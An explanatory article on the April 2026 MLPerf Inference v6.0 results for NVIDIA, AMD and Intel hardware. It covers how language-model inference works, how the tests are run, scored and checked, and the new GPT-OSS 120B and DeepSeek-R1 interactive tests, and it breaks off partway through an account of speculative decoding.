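# MLPerf Inference v6.0: the April 2026 results for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware

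## What MLPerf Inference is and what was published in April 2026

MLPerf Inference is a suite of standard tests that measure how fast computer systems run trained AI models. The industry consortium MLCommons runs it and publishes results about every six months, according to its working-group page, *MLPerf Inference*. Each round of results has a version number, and MLCommons published version 6.0 on 1 April 2026. Twenty-four organisations entered systems, most of them with chips from NVIDIA, AMD or Intel. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that all three chipmakers claimed top spots, each on different models, test scenarios and sizes of machine.

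MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Show Advances in Machine Learning Inference* (2022) defines inference as applying a trained model to new data. A chatbot does this every time somebody asks it a question. The operator pays for the servers however many answers they produce, so the cost of each answer depends heavily on how many the hardware can produce per second. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, describes data centres as "AI factories" whose output drives revenue. The underlying arithmetic is sound, since a software update that doubles a machine's output at the same power draw halves the hardware and electricity cost of each unit of text. The person waiting for the answer cares instead about how soon the text starts and how quickly the rest appears. There is a trade-off between these two kinds of speed because of how a language model produces text.

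### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. When a user pastes in a long contract and asks for a summary, the model first processes all the tokens of the contract and the request in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. This phase is called prefill. In the second phase, decode, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next step. Decode ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes.

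Each new token depends on all the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention. For each token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which all later tokens need. Serving software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and each decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry. The cache reduces the computation needed for decode, but *InferScale* (2026) notes that the computation needed for prefill grows with the square of the input's length, unless the server can reuse a stored cache from an earlier request with the same opening.

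The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size for one request as

$$M = 2 \cdot L \cdot \ell \cdot d \cdot \frac{h_{kv}}{h} \cdot b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the number of tokens so far, $d$ the width of the model's internal vectors and $b$ the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 stands for one key and one value. The fraction reflects a common economy: a model has $h$ attention heads, which run the mechanism side by side, but only $h_{kv}$ sets of keys and values, which the heads share. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the values are 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 8 sets for 32 heads, and 2 bytes. That comes to 128 KiB per token, or about 4 GB for a single request of 32,000 tokens. Four such requests need as much memory as the model's own eight billion parameters at the same precision. Larger models are hungrier. *From Tensor Buffer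 to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) works out about 40 GiB for a 128,000-token prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model. A GPU with 288 GB of memory, the most that any of the main datacenter chips in v6.0 offers, could hold six such prompts and nothing else, not even the model.

The two phases also strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill is limited by computing power because it does a lot of arithmetic on many tokens at once. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth because each step does little arithmetic but has to fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) links each phase to a delay that users notice: prefill accounts for most of the time to first token when prompts are long, and decode accounts for most of the time per output token when answers are long. A chip can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

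A server can fetch the parameters from memory once and use them in the same step for many users' requests, which is called batching. Larger batches benefit the operator by raising throughput, the whole system's output per second, but they slow each step for every user in the batch. Each request also brings its own cache, so memory eventually runs out as the batch grows. *Stream2LLM* explains that the system must then cap the batch or interrupt running requests. Small batches give each user quick answers but leave much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A figure in tokens per second therefore means little without the users' waiting times. MLPerf addresses this with several scenarios, some of which set limits on delay.

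The distinction between dense and mixture-of-experts models also matters for the April results. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so Llama 3.1 405B, also from Meta, uses all 405 billion. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in long chains of reasoning, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size but uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 thus has about 66% more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but uses roughly an eleventh as many per token.

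Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic and memory traffic but not memory capacity, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory. Even at four bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 fills about 336 GB, more than any single GPU in the round holds. Several GPUs must therefore share the model, and the links between them affect the score. MLPerf has tested models of this type since v4.1 in August 2024, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024).

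### MLCommons and the people who write the tests

MLPerf is older than MLCommons, the consortium that now runs it. The timeline in MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles* begins in February 2018, when engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley met. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) recalls that everyone in the room had doubts because machine learning was a poorly understood random process that ran on extremely diverse software. The first suite, for training, came out on 2 May 2018, and inference tests came later. The group founded MLCommons in December 2020 with more than 50 members. According to MLCommons' account from when it enlarged the board for 2021, the founding board included Harvard professor Vijay Janapa Reddi and representatives of Alibaba, Facebook AI, Google and NVIDIA. The consortium now has over 125 members,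 whose fees fund it. Membership is open to companies, academics, nonprofits, government bodies and individuals, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*.

The companies that compete in MLPerf therefore also fund it, and their employees write the tests. Two people chair the working group for inference, Miro Hodak of AMD and Frank Han of Dell. Under them, a task force prepares each new test. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, a message from the head of MLPerf to the group's mailing list, named the people responsible:

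| New or updated test in v6.0 | Chair of the task force | Others named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 interactive and GPT-OSS 120B (language) | Viraat Chandra, NVIDIA | staff of AMD and NVIDIA |
| Qwen3-VL (images and text) | Shang Wang, NVIDIA | staff of Shopify and NVIDIA |
| Text-to-video | Tin-Yin Lai, NVIDIA, and Akshat Tripathi, Krai | none |
| DLRMv3 (recommendations) | Linjian Ma, Meta | none |
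| YOLOv11 (object detection) | Manpreet Sokhi, Dell | staff of AMD |

NVIDIA employees chaired or co-chaired the work on four of the five new or updated datacenter tests. NVIDIA thanks two of them, Chandra and Lai, for their part in its own v6.0 results. AMD is in a similar position, since Hodak co-wrote *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), a guide to repeating the company's runs.

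Building a test probably gives a company a head start in tuning for it, but it is hard to say how much this matters. Rivals sit on some of the same task forces and review one another's results, and few people outside these companies have the machines or expertise to build the tests. Companies with early knowledge of a test also don't always enter it. Hodak worked on the DeepSeek-R1 update, but AMD submitted no DeepSeek-R1 result in April.

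### The April 2026 round

Five of the eleven data centre tests in version 6.0 were new or updated. Four introduced new models: GPT-OSS 120B, a language model from OpenAI with openly available parameters; Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text; a text-to-video model; and the recommendation model DLRMv3. The fifth, the DeepSeek-R1 test introduced in v5.1, gained a scenario with tighter limits on delay. The edge suite, for smaller systems outside the data centre, gained one new test, for object detection. taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* quotes Han as calling this the most significant revision the inference suite had ever had.

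Participation, however, fell from the 27 organisations that insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* lists for September 2025 to 24 in April 2026. Three of the 24 were newcomers: the manufacturers Inventec and Netweb Technologies, and the Stevens Institute of Technology. Six organisations from the earlier list were missing, including Microsoft's cloud service Azure and the chipmaker Broadcom. The other four had all first entered in v5.1, so the regular participants changed little. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference Delivers Power Efficiency and Performance Gains* (2023) had already counted 25, so 24 was not a record even before v5.1, although Kanter called it one. His message also repeats several highlights of the v5.1 release, including five newly available processors and 50% gains on the Llama 2 70B test, which are probably leftovers from the older text.

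Most submitters build servers or rent out computing power rather than make the chips they test. NVIDIA names 14 partners that submitted on its hardware, and AMD names nine. Six firms, including Dell and Supermicro, appear on both lists. Google took part as one of NVIDIA's partners but entered none of its own AI chips, called TPUs, including the current generation, Ironwood. Its last TPU results date from v5.0 in April 2025, according to taekim. Cerebras, a maker of specialised inference chips, also has no entry in v6.0, as The Decoder points out, so the top score in a test is the best only among the systems submitted.

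Six products carry most of the claims that the chipmakers made:

- NVIDIA's B200 is a GPU of the company's Blackwell generation and, in eight-GPU servers, the usual yardstick for AMD's comparisons.
- NVIDIA's B300 belongs to the newer Blackwell Ultra line; a server with eight of them has 2.3 TB of GPU memory, by Supermicro's specification.
- NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a rack that links 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, four to a node, so that they can run one large model together.
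- AMD's Instinct MI355X is a datacenter GPU with up to 288 GB of memory and support for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic.
- Intel's Arc Pro B70 is a graphics card for workstations with 32 GB of memory, which Intel tested in sets of four.
- Intel's Xeon 6 is a general-purpose server processor that can run smaller models with no GPU at all.

In April 2026, AMD told taekim that it planned to submit DeepSeek-R1 results in future. The next round, v6.1, followed in September, and HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs ranked first on that model.

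In April, NVIDIA said it had the highest throughput across the widest range of models and scenarios. AMD announced its first results above a million tokens a second, from clusters of 87 and 94 GPUs, and Digital Terminal reprinted its text as *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*. Intel said the Arc Pro B70 ran up to 1.8 times as fast as the older B60, and that Intel was still the only server processor maker to submit results for its processors without a GPU.

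## How a test is run, scored and checked

For each MLPerf test, MLCommons fixes the exact version of the model, the input data, the preprocessing and the accuracy that the answers must reach (AIwire, 2025). It also supplies a reference implementation, a plain working program that runs the model, which submitters rewrite to suit their own hardware. When the suite began, *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) set out the principle that MLPerf prescribes the task and submitters decide how to carry it out, so that chips of very different design can compete. Many of the present rules go back to that paper, although the models in the first round only recognised images or translated sentences.

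### The load generator and the four scenarios

A program called LoadGen simulates users. It sends requests to the system, records when the answers come back, and reports the system's speed and whether the run was valid. All submitters must use the same code, and *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings*, MLCommons' documentation for the program, rules out local changes to it. LoadGen contains nothing specific to any one model, so submitters enter the limits on delay in a settings file. LoadGen copies these settings into its log, where reviewers can check them.

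The order and timing of the requests depend on a random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. Under the 2024 version of MLCommons' general submission rules, the chair of the submitters' group hands out the seed a week before the deadline. Reddi and colleagues banned any tuning that exploits the seed, because real traffic is unpredictable.

The pattern in which LoadGen sends requests is the scenario. Four scenarios matter for the April results:

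| Scenario | How requests arrive | Limit on delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | all at the start | none | throughput |
| Server | at random, at a set average rate | set for each test, at the 99th percentile | highest load at which the limits hold |
| Interactive | as in server | tighter than in server | as in server |
| Single stream | one at a time, each after the previous answer | none | 90th-percentile delay |

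Offline suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising an archive overnight. In a sample log that Arunachalam and colleagues print for Llama 2 70B on eight MI355X GPUs, the median delay is 67 minutes, and the run is still valid. At the other extreme, single stream gives the system only one request at a time, so it cannot batch. Text-to-video uses single stream in v6.0.

In the server and interactive scenarios, requests arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). At an average of 80 a second, 65 requests may arrive in one second and 95 in the next. In 2019, the response-time limits were 250 milliseconds or less for the whole answer. Language models can take far longer than that to finish, so their tests instead limit the time to first token and the time per output token. A run passes if at least 99% of requests stay within each limit. The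 published score for a language model is the number of tokens per second the system completed during a valid run.

MLPerf added the Interactive scenario in v5.0, in April 2025. LoadGen has no separate mode for it, and AMD's sample log of an interactive run is labelled "Server". The original paper's fourth scenario was multistream, which imitates a car with several cameras and isn't required by any of the datacentre tests.

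### Why the server score usually falls below the offline score

Submitters have to find the highest valid load by hand because LoadGen does not search for it, according to MLCommons' guide to the Llama 3.1 8B test. This rate is usually around 80% of the offline rate but can drop below 50% on some systems. A run at too high a rate is invalid.

An example with invented numbers shows where the missing 20% goes. Suppose a server handles one request at a time and needs 10 milliseconds on average, so it finishes 100 requests a second when it always has work. Its offline score is 100. For the server scenario, let the limit be 250 milliseconds from a request's arrival to its answer. If processing times vary at random (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution), queueing theory gives the share of requests that take longer than a time $t$ as

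$$P(\text{delay} > t) = e^{-(\mu - \lambda)t}$$

where $\mu$ is the 100 requests a second that the server can finish and $\lambda$ is the arrival rate. The submitter raises $\lambda$ until more than 1 request in 100 misses the limit:

| Requests per second (invented) | Average delay | Requests over 250 ms | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 0.0004% | valid |
| 80 | 50 ms | 0.67% | valid |
| 81 | 53 ms | 0.87% | valid |
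| 82 | 56 ms | 1.11% | invalid |
| 90 | 100 ms | 8.2% | invalid |
| 95 | 200 ms | 29% | invalid |

The server score is 81 requests a second. At 82, the average delay is still less than a quarter of the limit, but bursts of arrivals create queues, and requests at the back of a queue are late. The server needs the idle 19% of its capacity to clear these queues. With a tighter limit of 100 milliseconds, as in an interactive test, the same machine would score 53.

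Latency limits usually lower the score further by restricting batch size. Suppose each decode step takes 20 milliseconds plus 0.25 milliseconds for every request in the batch, and memory has room for 600 requests (these figures are also invented). Offline, the system can run all 600 at once, so each step takes 170 milliseconds and produces 600 tokens, or about 3,530 a second. If the rules allow only 80 milliseconds per output token, the batch can hold 240 requests and throughput falls to 3,000 tokens a second. With a limit of 40 milliseconds, the batch can hold 80 requests and throughput falls to 2,000 tokens a second.

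Real submissions vary widely. Red Hat, a software company, submitted results on several makes of GPU, and Nebius, a cloud provider, reports its scores in *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*. The AMD figures below come from the sample logs in AMD's guide. The last column matters because the table mixes different machines and tests.

| System and test | Offline | Server | Server as share of offline |
|---|---|---|---|
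| Red Hat, 8 H200 GPUs, Qwen3-VL | 18.02 samples/s | 11.05 samples/s | 61% |
| Red Hat, 8 B200 GPUs, GPT-OSS 120B | 93,071 tokens/s | 71,588 tokens/s | 77% |
| AMD, 8 MI355X GPUs, GPT-OSS 120B | 95,004 tokens/s | 82,136 tokens/s | 86% |
| AMD, 8 MI355X GPUs, Llama 2 70B | 103,480 tokens/s | 100,282 tokens/s | 97% |
| Nebius, largest system, GPT-OSS 120B | 1,046,150 tokens/s | 1,096,770 tokens/s | 105% |

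A system can work through its offline requests at the pace of its server run, so Nebius probably got its result by tuning its server run better than its offline run. In the first round, Reddi and colleagues found that systems lost from 3% to more than 50% of their offline throughput in the server scenario, and the loss on one model was a poor guide to the loss on another. A system's lead in offline throughput may therefore shrink or disappear when users are waiting for responses.

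Much of a submitter's work goes into speeding up the slowest 1% of requests. Red Hat's setup for GPT-OSS 120B at first had a 99th-percentile time to first token of 3.4 seconds, above the 3-second limit. An automated search through the software's settings reduced it to 2.1 seconds on the same hardware.

A percentile so close to the edge takes many requests to measure. Reddi and colleagues calculated the number in the same way as the sample size of an opinion poll:

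$$n = z^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{m^2}, \qquad m = \frac{1-p}{20}$$

Here $p$ is the percentile, 0.99, $m$ is the margin of error, 0.05 percentage points, and $z$ is 2.576 for 99% confidence. That gives 262,742 requests, rounded up to 270,336. Long answers make such runs impractical, and the new DeepSeek-R1 interactive test requires only 4,388 requests, according to MLCommons' description of the v6.0 language tests. One per cent of 4,388 is about 44 requests, and chance typically moves that count by six or seven. LoadGen therefore applies a check called early stopping, which accepts a short run only if late requests are rare enough to rule out luck. The 2019 rules also required five server runs and counted the worst, but one run is now enough.

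### LoadGen++

The traditional LoadGen and the model server run as a single local process with shared dependencies (MLCommons, 2026). This worked well for image recognition, but a company that offers a chatbot runs serving software such as the open-source program vLLM, which receives requests over a network, queues them and groups them into batches. Submitters could already run LoadGen across a network, but they had to write the connecting software themselves.

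Version 6.0 offered an optional new harness, LoadGen++, in which the load generator is a separate client that sends requests to a model server through a standard interface such as HTTP. The submitter only has to give the client the server's address. MLCommons' documentation lists an offline mode and a Poisson mode, as before, and built-in accuracy tests. Several worker processes send requests in parallel so that the client can keep up with a whole rack of GPUs.

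The score now covers the serving software as customers would use it, including the handling of each network request. This makes the test more realistic and saves submitters from writing much custom code. It may also be somewhat slower than a direct call inside one process, so the choice of harness is another possible difference between two entries. Red Hat, which helps to develop vLLM, counts 20 submitters that used it in v6.0, up from five in v5.1, so the new design fits what most submitters already run. The client's core contributors include NVIDIA staff, among them Viraat Chandra, who also chaired the task force for the new language tests. MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons programme, uses the same approach.

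### The accuracy run

A performance run measures speed. By default, LoadGen does not save the answers during this run, because logging them would take time. Submitters therefore do a second run, in which LoadGen sends the whole dataset and saves every answer for a script to score. In 2019 most tests required 99% of the accuracy of the reference model, which used 32-bit numbers. The reference version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, got 76.46% of images right, so a submission needed at least 75.70%. Some later tests also have a stricter variant that requires 99.9%. For DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0, the results table on NVIDIA's site lists the target as 99% of the 16-bit model's accuracy.

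Accuracy floors matter more as number formats shrink, because without them the submitter who degraded the model most would win. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Formats such as NVFP4 and MXFP4 limit the damage by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor, but they still round heavily. Decode spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, so halving their size can nearly double its speed.

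NVIDIA reports that NVFP4 meets the closed division's accuracy requirements on several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 70B. AMD submitted its first 4-bit results to the open division in v5.1, though it said they met all the closed division's rules. Accuracy is judged only as pass or fail, so a system that loses 0.9% of the model's accuracy gets the same credit as one that loses nothing. This gives submitters an incentive to trade accuracy for speed within the permitted limit.

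Using two separate runs could also let a submitter calculate less carefully in the performance run than in the accuracy run. Compliance tests are meant to prevent this. One of the original tests saves a random sample of answers during a performance run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Another changes the random seed and checks whether the system is still as fast.

GPT-OSS 120B needed new compliance tests because it uses different datasets for speed and accuracy. TEST07 checks accuracy on one of the accuracy datasets while the system runs in performance mode. TEST09 checks that the average answer length is within 10% of the reference implementation's, since shorter answers reduce the work and the cache size. The 2024 rules covered models unevenly, requiring three compliance tests for ResNet-50, one for Llama 2 70B and none for GPT-J, an older language model.

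### What submitters may change

Submitters can change much of their implementation as long as it meets the accuracy floor. They may choose the number format and use a small dataset from MLPerf to calibrate it. They may rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, or merge several operations into one. They can also vary the batch size and process requests out of order. On Qwen3-VL, where the images differ in resolution by up to a factor of 20, Red Hat ran the shortest jobs first. The original rules exclude the preparation of inputs in a convenient form from the measured time, because Reddi and colleagues saw no way to define that step fairly for every kind of device.

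In the closed division, submitters may not retrain the model or prune it, which means removing parameters that contribute little. Everyone must start from the reference parameters so that all systems run the same model. Submitters also may not exploit knowledge of the test data.

The rules also ban storing answers for reuse, although real services do this routinely. Reddi and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which does not retranslate "I love you", one of its most frequent requests, each time. But the benefit depends on how often requests repeat, which varies between applications, and the test datasets are so small that a large system could store every answer. A compliance test checks for stored answers by comparing the speed on repeated samples with the speed on unique ones. The ban does not cover the KV cache within a single request, which is a normal part of running the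 model.

### Divisions and availability

These restrictions apply in full to the closed division, which exists to compare systems. In that division, MLCommons' *Submission Rules* requires performance and accuracy runs for all of a test's scenarios, so a company cannot enter a language model in the offline scenario and skip the server scenario. Each company can still choose which tests to enter. MLPerf has never had an overall score, because any weighting of the tests would be subjective.

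In the open division, submitters may change or retrain the model and set their own accuracy targets, but they must document the differences. Some open entries stay close to the standard, as AMD said its 4-bit results in v5.1 did. In v6.0, Red Hat's GPT-OSS 120B result on AMD's MI350X is an open entry. Open results can be sound, but readers need to know how they differ from other results before comparing them.

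Each entry also belongs to an availability category:

- *Available* systems must have a price, and at least one outside customer must have received or rented one. Others must be able to buy or rent one by the submission date, and the software must be available as well.
- *Preview* systems must become available by the next round or within 140 days, whichever is later. The submitter then has to enter the system again and match the earlier score, or MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid.
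- *Research, development or internal* covers everything else, such as prototypes and hardware that a company keeps for itself.

"Available" is a modest promise for the largest machines. The 2024 rules accept a lead time of a few months and limited supply.

### Review by rivals and publication

The finished submission is a folder of logs, settings and code. MLCommons' *Submission Generation* describes a checker program that submitters run on the folder before uploading it. The upload is encrypted, so nobody sees a rival's scores before the deadline. Half an hour after the deadline, the group's chair sends everyone a summary. In the model timetable, publication follows 26 days later.

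During the first week, each submitter must review at least one other submission and may inspect all of them, including the code. The rules pair reviewers by the number of results they entered, so the largest submitters tend to check each other. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The submitter can accept the objection and fix the problem, or contest it before a review committee that includes all submitters. If the committee cannot reach "grudging consensus", it votes, with one vote per organisation. Companies may vote on their own cases. The rules explicitly put balancing interests ahead of avoiding conflicts of interest. The last resort for breaking a tie is a random number generator.

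Competitors have the knowledge and motive to find each other's mistakes, and early evidence suggests that they do. In the first round, peer review turned up about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed results, and MLPerf released 166. Kanter names Oana Balmau and Scott Wasson as leaders of the v6.0 review. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so the number of objections they handled is not public. There is also an audit process, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, by Jiang of NVIDIA, lets auditors examine anything they find suspicious.

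Submitters can withdraw some or all of their results until the third week, long after they have seen everyone else's, so the published table may lack some that compared badly. Published results can also contain small errors. The committee may waive a fix that would change performance by less than 2%, and after publication the rules provide for challenges only where the fix would lower performance by more than 5%. A lead of two or three per cent is therefore weak evidence that one system is faster.

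Results and code become public on the same day, and each system gets an entry number. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, for example, cites entry 6.0-0076 for its claim of up to 2.5 million tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, which is an offline score according to a footnote. Anyone can look up the entry to see the hardware, software and division. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allows comparisons only within the same test and scenario and between compatible versions. Advertisers must also state any difference in division, category or number of chips. MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has changed or invalidated since publication.

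## The new language-model tests: GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 interactive

GPT-OSS 120B is the first MLPerf inference test to use different data for its speed run and its accuracy run. The other new language workload, the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1, keeps the old questions but sets a much tighter limit on delay. To make that limit reachable, MLCommons wrote its first rules for speculative decoding, a technique that lets a model produce several tokens in one step.

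### GPT-OSS 120B and its two datasets

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B is a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters. It uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, about a seventh of what DeepSeek-R1 uses. Accenture's model catalogue lists 36 layers with 128 experts in each, of which four are used for each token, and a 4-bit format that lets the whole model fit on one 80 GB GPU. A server with eight GPUs can therefore run eight complete copies at once, which DeepSeek-R1 is too large to do. Red Hat's entry ran GPT-OSS 120B this way, with a scheduler that distributed requests among the copies.

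Developers can set GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning effort to low, medium or high in the system prompt. Higher effort means longer chains of reasoning and better answers. When vLLM's developers ran the model on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got 51.2% right at low effort, 79.6% at medium and 93.0% at high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 65.3%, 72.4% and 79.4%.

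Companies use such models for both quick routine jobs and hard problems, and MLCommons says it split the data to reflect this. The speed run has the model summarise medical articles from the PubMed database at low effort. The accuracy run gives it hard problems in mathematics, science and coding at high effort. Using one dataset for both runs would have been a poor compromise, partly because summaries are hard to grade. The Llama 3.1 8B test, which uses news articles, scores them by counting the words and phrases they share with a reference summary, which could easily miss damage to a model's reasoning. Hard problems would have been easy to grade, but using them for the speed run would have repeated the DeepSeek-R1 test, which already measures speed on long chains of reasoning.

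The articles average about 5,000 tokens and the summaries about 1,250, with a cap of 10,240. According to Red Hat, the inputs range from 600 to 15,000 tokens, with a long tail of large ones. A very long article can delay the first token of other requests while the server processes it.

The accuracy run allows up to 32,768 tokens per answer and has the model attempt each question several times:

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Attempts at each | Target |
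|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 30 | 8 | 82.92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 198 | 5 | 74.95% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | programming tasks | 1,055 | 3 | 84.68% |

The score is the average over all attempts, not the best of them. Repeats matter most for AIME because it has only 30 questions. A single lucky answer would move the score by 3.3 percentage points with one attempt per question, but moves it by only 0.4 points with eight. The target of 82.92% corresponds to 199 correct answers out of 240.

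MLCommons' announcement is inconsistent about which year's AIME the benchmark uses. Its list of targets gives AIME 2024, but its account of how the task force chose the thresholds gives AIME 2025. The 2025 edition is more likely, since NVIDIA's results tables for v6.0 and v6.1 both list it. The official rules would settle the question, but the number of answers doesn't, because both years have 30 questions.

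NVIDIA's tables also list the target differently, as 99% of a combined score of 83.13%, which is 82.3%. MLCommons' three targets average 82.4% when weighted by the number of answers, so the overall requirement is almost the same. But under a combined target, good results in coding could make up for poor ones in science.

In vLLM's runs, medium-effort scores missed the AIME and GPQA targets, so a submitter probably could not shorten the accuracy run by lowering the effort. High-effort scores exceeded the targets by 10 points on AIME and 4 on GPQA. Part of that gap may come from the cap on answer length, because vLLM's setup allowed up to 131,072 tokens for the prompt and answer combined.

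### Guarding against the gap between speed and accuracy

Splitting the data creates a loophole because nobody grades the medical summaries. The older compliance test compares answers from the two runs, so it cannot work when the runs share no questions.

A careless submitter could, for example, use coarser number formats in the speed run or change how the model picks its experts. Lambda, a cloud provider, reports that a technique it calls Smart Expert Routing cut its 99th-percentile time to first token by 31% in v6.0. Such a change can be sound, but sending tokens to different experts can change the answers, so someone has to check them under the settings used in the speed run.

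TEST07 does this by running the GPQA questions in performance mode and grading the answers. The task force chose only one of the three accuracy datasets because rerunning all three would have taken too much computing time. The test closes most of the loophole, but it doesn't grade summaries. GPQA questions are short compared with a 5,000-token article, so a setting that made the model worse only at reading long documents might still pass.

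TEST09 requires the average summary to be within 10% of the reference length, which guards against answers that are too long as well as too short. Long answers can raise the score because it counts only output tokens. Suppose that reading an article takes a system as much time as writing 250 tokens (an invented figure). If the system writes a 1,250-token summary, it spends 83% of its time writing. If it pads the summary to 2,500 tokens, that share rises to 91% and the score goes up by 9%, minus any slowdown from the larger cache. The reader then waits nearly twice as long for the full summary.

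The 10% margin still allows real differences in summary length. In the sample offline log that Arunachalam and colleagues print for eight MI355X GPUs, 95,004 tokens and 69.17 requests a second work out to 1,373 tokens per summary. That is 9.9% above MLCommons' average of 1,250, but that average looks rounded, so the distance from the real limit is uncertain. In the extreme case, if one system produced summaries 10% longer than the reference and another produced them 10% shorter, the second would finish 22% more summaries at the same number of tokens per second. The logs also include requests per second, so this is easy to check.

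### What the limits mean for one user

A limit on the time per output token sets a minimum speed for each user, which is 1,000 divided by the limit in milliseconds:

| Test and scenario | Time to first token | Time per output token | Minimum speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2 s | 80 ms | 12.5 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 66.7 tokens/s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 3 s | 80 ms | 12.5 tokens/s |
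| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 2 s | 15 ms (MLCommons) or 20 ms (NVIDIA) | 66.7 or 50 tokens/s |

All of these are 99th-percentile limits. The sources disagree about the last row, where MLCommons gives 15 milliseconds and NVIDIA gives 20. NVIDIA's tables for both v6.0 and v6.1 show 20, and they list 15 for DeepSeek-R1, so a copying error by NVIDIA seems unlikely. MLCommons may have repeated the DeepSeek-R1 figure by mistake. NVIDIA's figure is a third higher, which would matter a good deal to anyone tuning a system to just meet the limit.

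Either limit can constrain a system's performance. Red Hat first had to reduce its time to first token on GPT-OSS 120B. In AMD's sample server run, the 99th-percentile time to first token was 1.35 seconds, less than half of what the rules allow, but the time per output token was 72.6 milliseconds, close to the limit of 80. A user in that run waited 93 seconds on average for a complete summary.

DeepSeek-R1 makes users wait longer for an answer because it writes out its reasoning first. In v5.1, MLCommons set the server limits as a compromise between responsiveness and the heavy computation that such a model needs. The test caps answers at 20,000 tokens, which take about 27 minutes at the minimum server speed and five minutes at the minimum interactive speed. The first token is usually just the start of the reasoning, so the time per output token matters far more to the user than the half-second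 difference between the server and interactive limits on time to first token.

The interactive scenario uses the same 4,388 questions as the server scenario. They come from AIME, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). A script checks for an exact match with the right answer, or runs the program if the task was to write code. The accuracy target is also the same, at 99% of the reference model's score of 81.9132%, or about 81.1%. MLCommons describes the reference as an 8-bit model, while NVIDIA describes it as a 16-bit one. The v6.1 round kept the limits and the target.

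Meeting the 15-millisecond limit requires small batches, which can greatly reduce throughput. The best score NVIDIA lists for eight B300 GPUs falls from 60,413 tokens a second in the server scenario to 4,935 in the interactive one.

### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that small batches leave idle. A small component that needs little computation predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. Checking is faster than generating because the main model can process several known tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt during prefill.

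With three guesses at a time, one round goes as follows:

1. The draft component guesses the next three tokens, one after another.
2. The main model processes the three guesses in a single pass. The pass gives the main model's own choice for each of the three positions and for the position after them.
3. The software compares guesses and choices from left to right. It keeps the guesses that match and discards everything from the first mismatch onwards.
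4. It then adds one token from the main model: the correct choice at the point of the mismatch, or a fourth token if all three guesses matched.

Suppose the answer so far reads "The train travels at" and the draft is "60", "miles", "per". The main model would have produced "60", "miles", "an", so the software keeps the first two tokens, replaces "per" with "an", and gains three tokens from one pass. If no drafted token had matched, the pass would still have produced one token, as in ordinary decoding, but with extra time for drafting and checking. If the main model accepts 3, 1, 2, 0 and 3 drafted tokens over five passes, the system produces 14 tokens, nine from the drafts and five from the main model. Ordinary decoding would have produced five tokens in the same number of passes.

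If each guess has the same chance $a$ of being right, given that those before it were right, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$E = 1 + a + a^2 + a^3$$

because the second guess counts only if the first was right, and the third only if both were. Take a system that needs 30 milliseconds for an ordinary decode step and 36 for a step with drafting and checking (invented timings):

| Chance that a guess is right | Tokens per pass | Time per output token | Within 15 ms |
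|---|---|---|---|
| no drafting | 1 | 30 ms | no |
| 50% | 1.88 | 19.2 ms | no |
| 70% | 2.53 | 14.2 ms | yes |
| 80% | 2.95 | 12.2 ms | yes |
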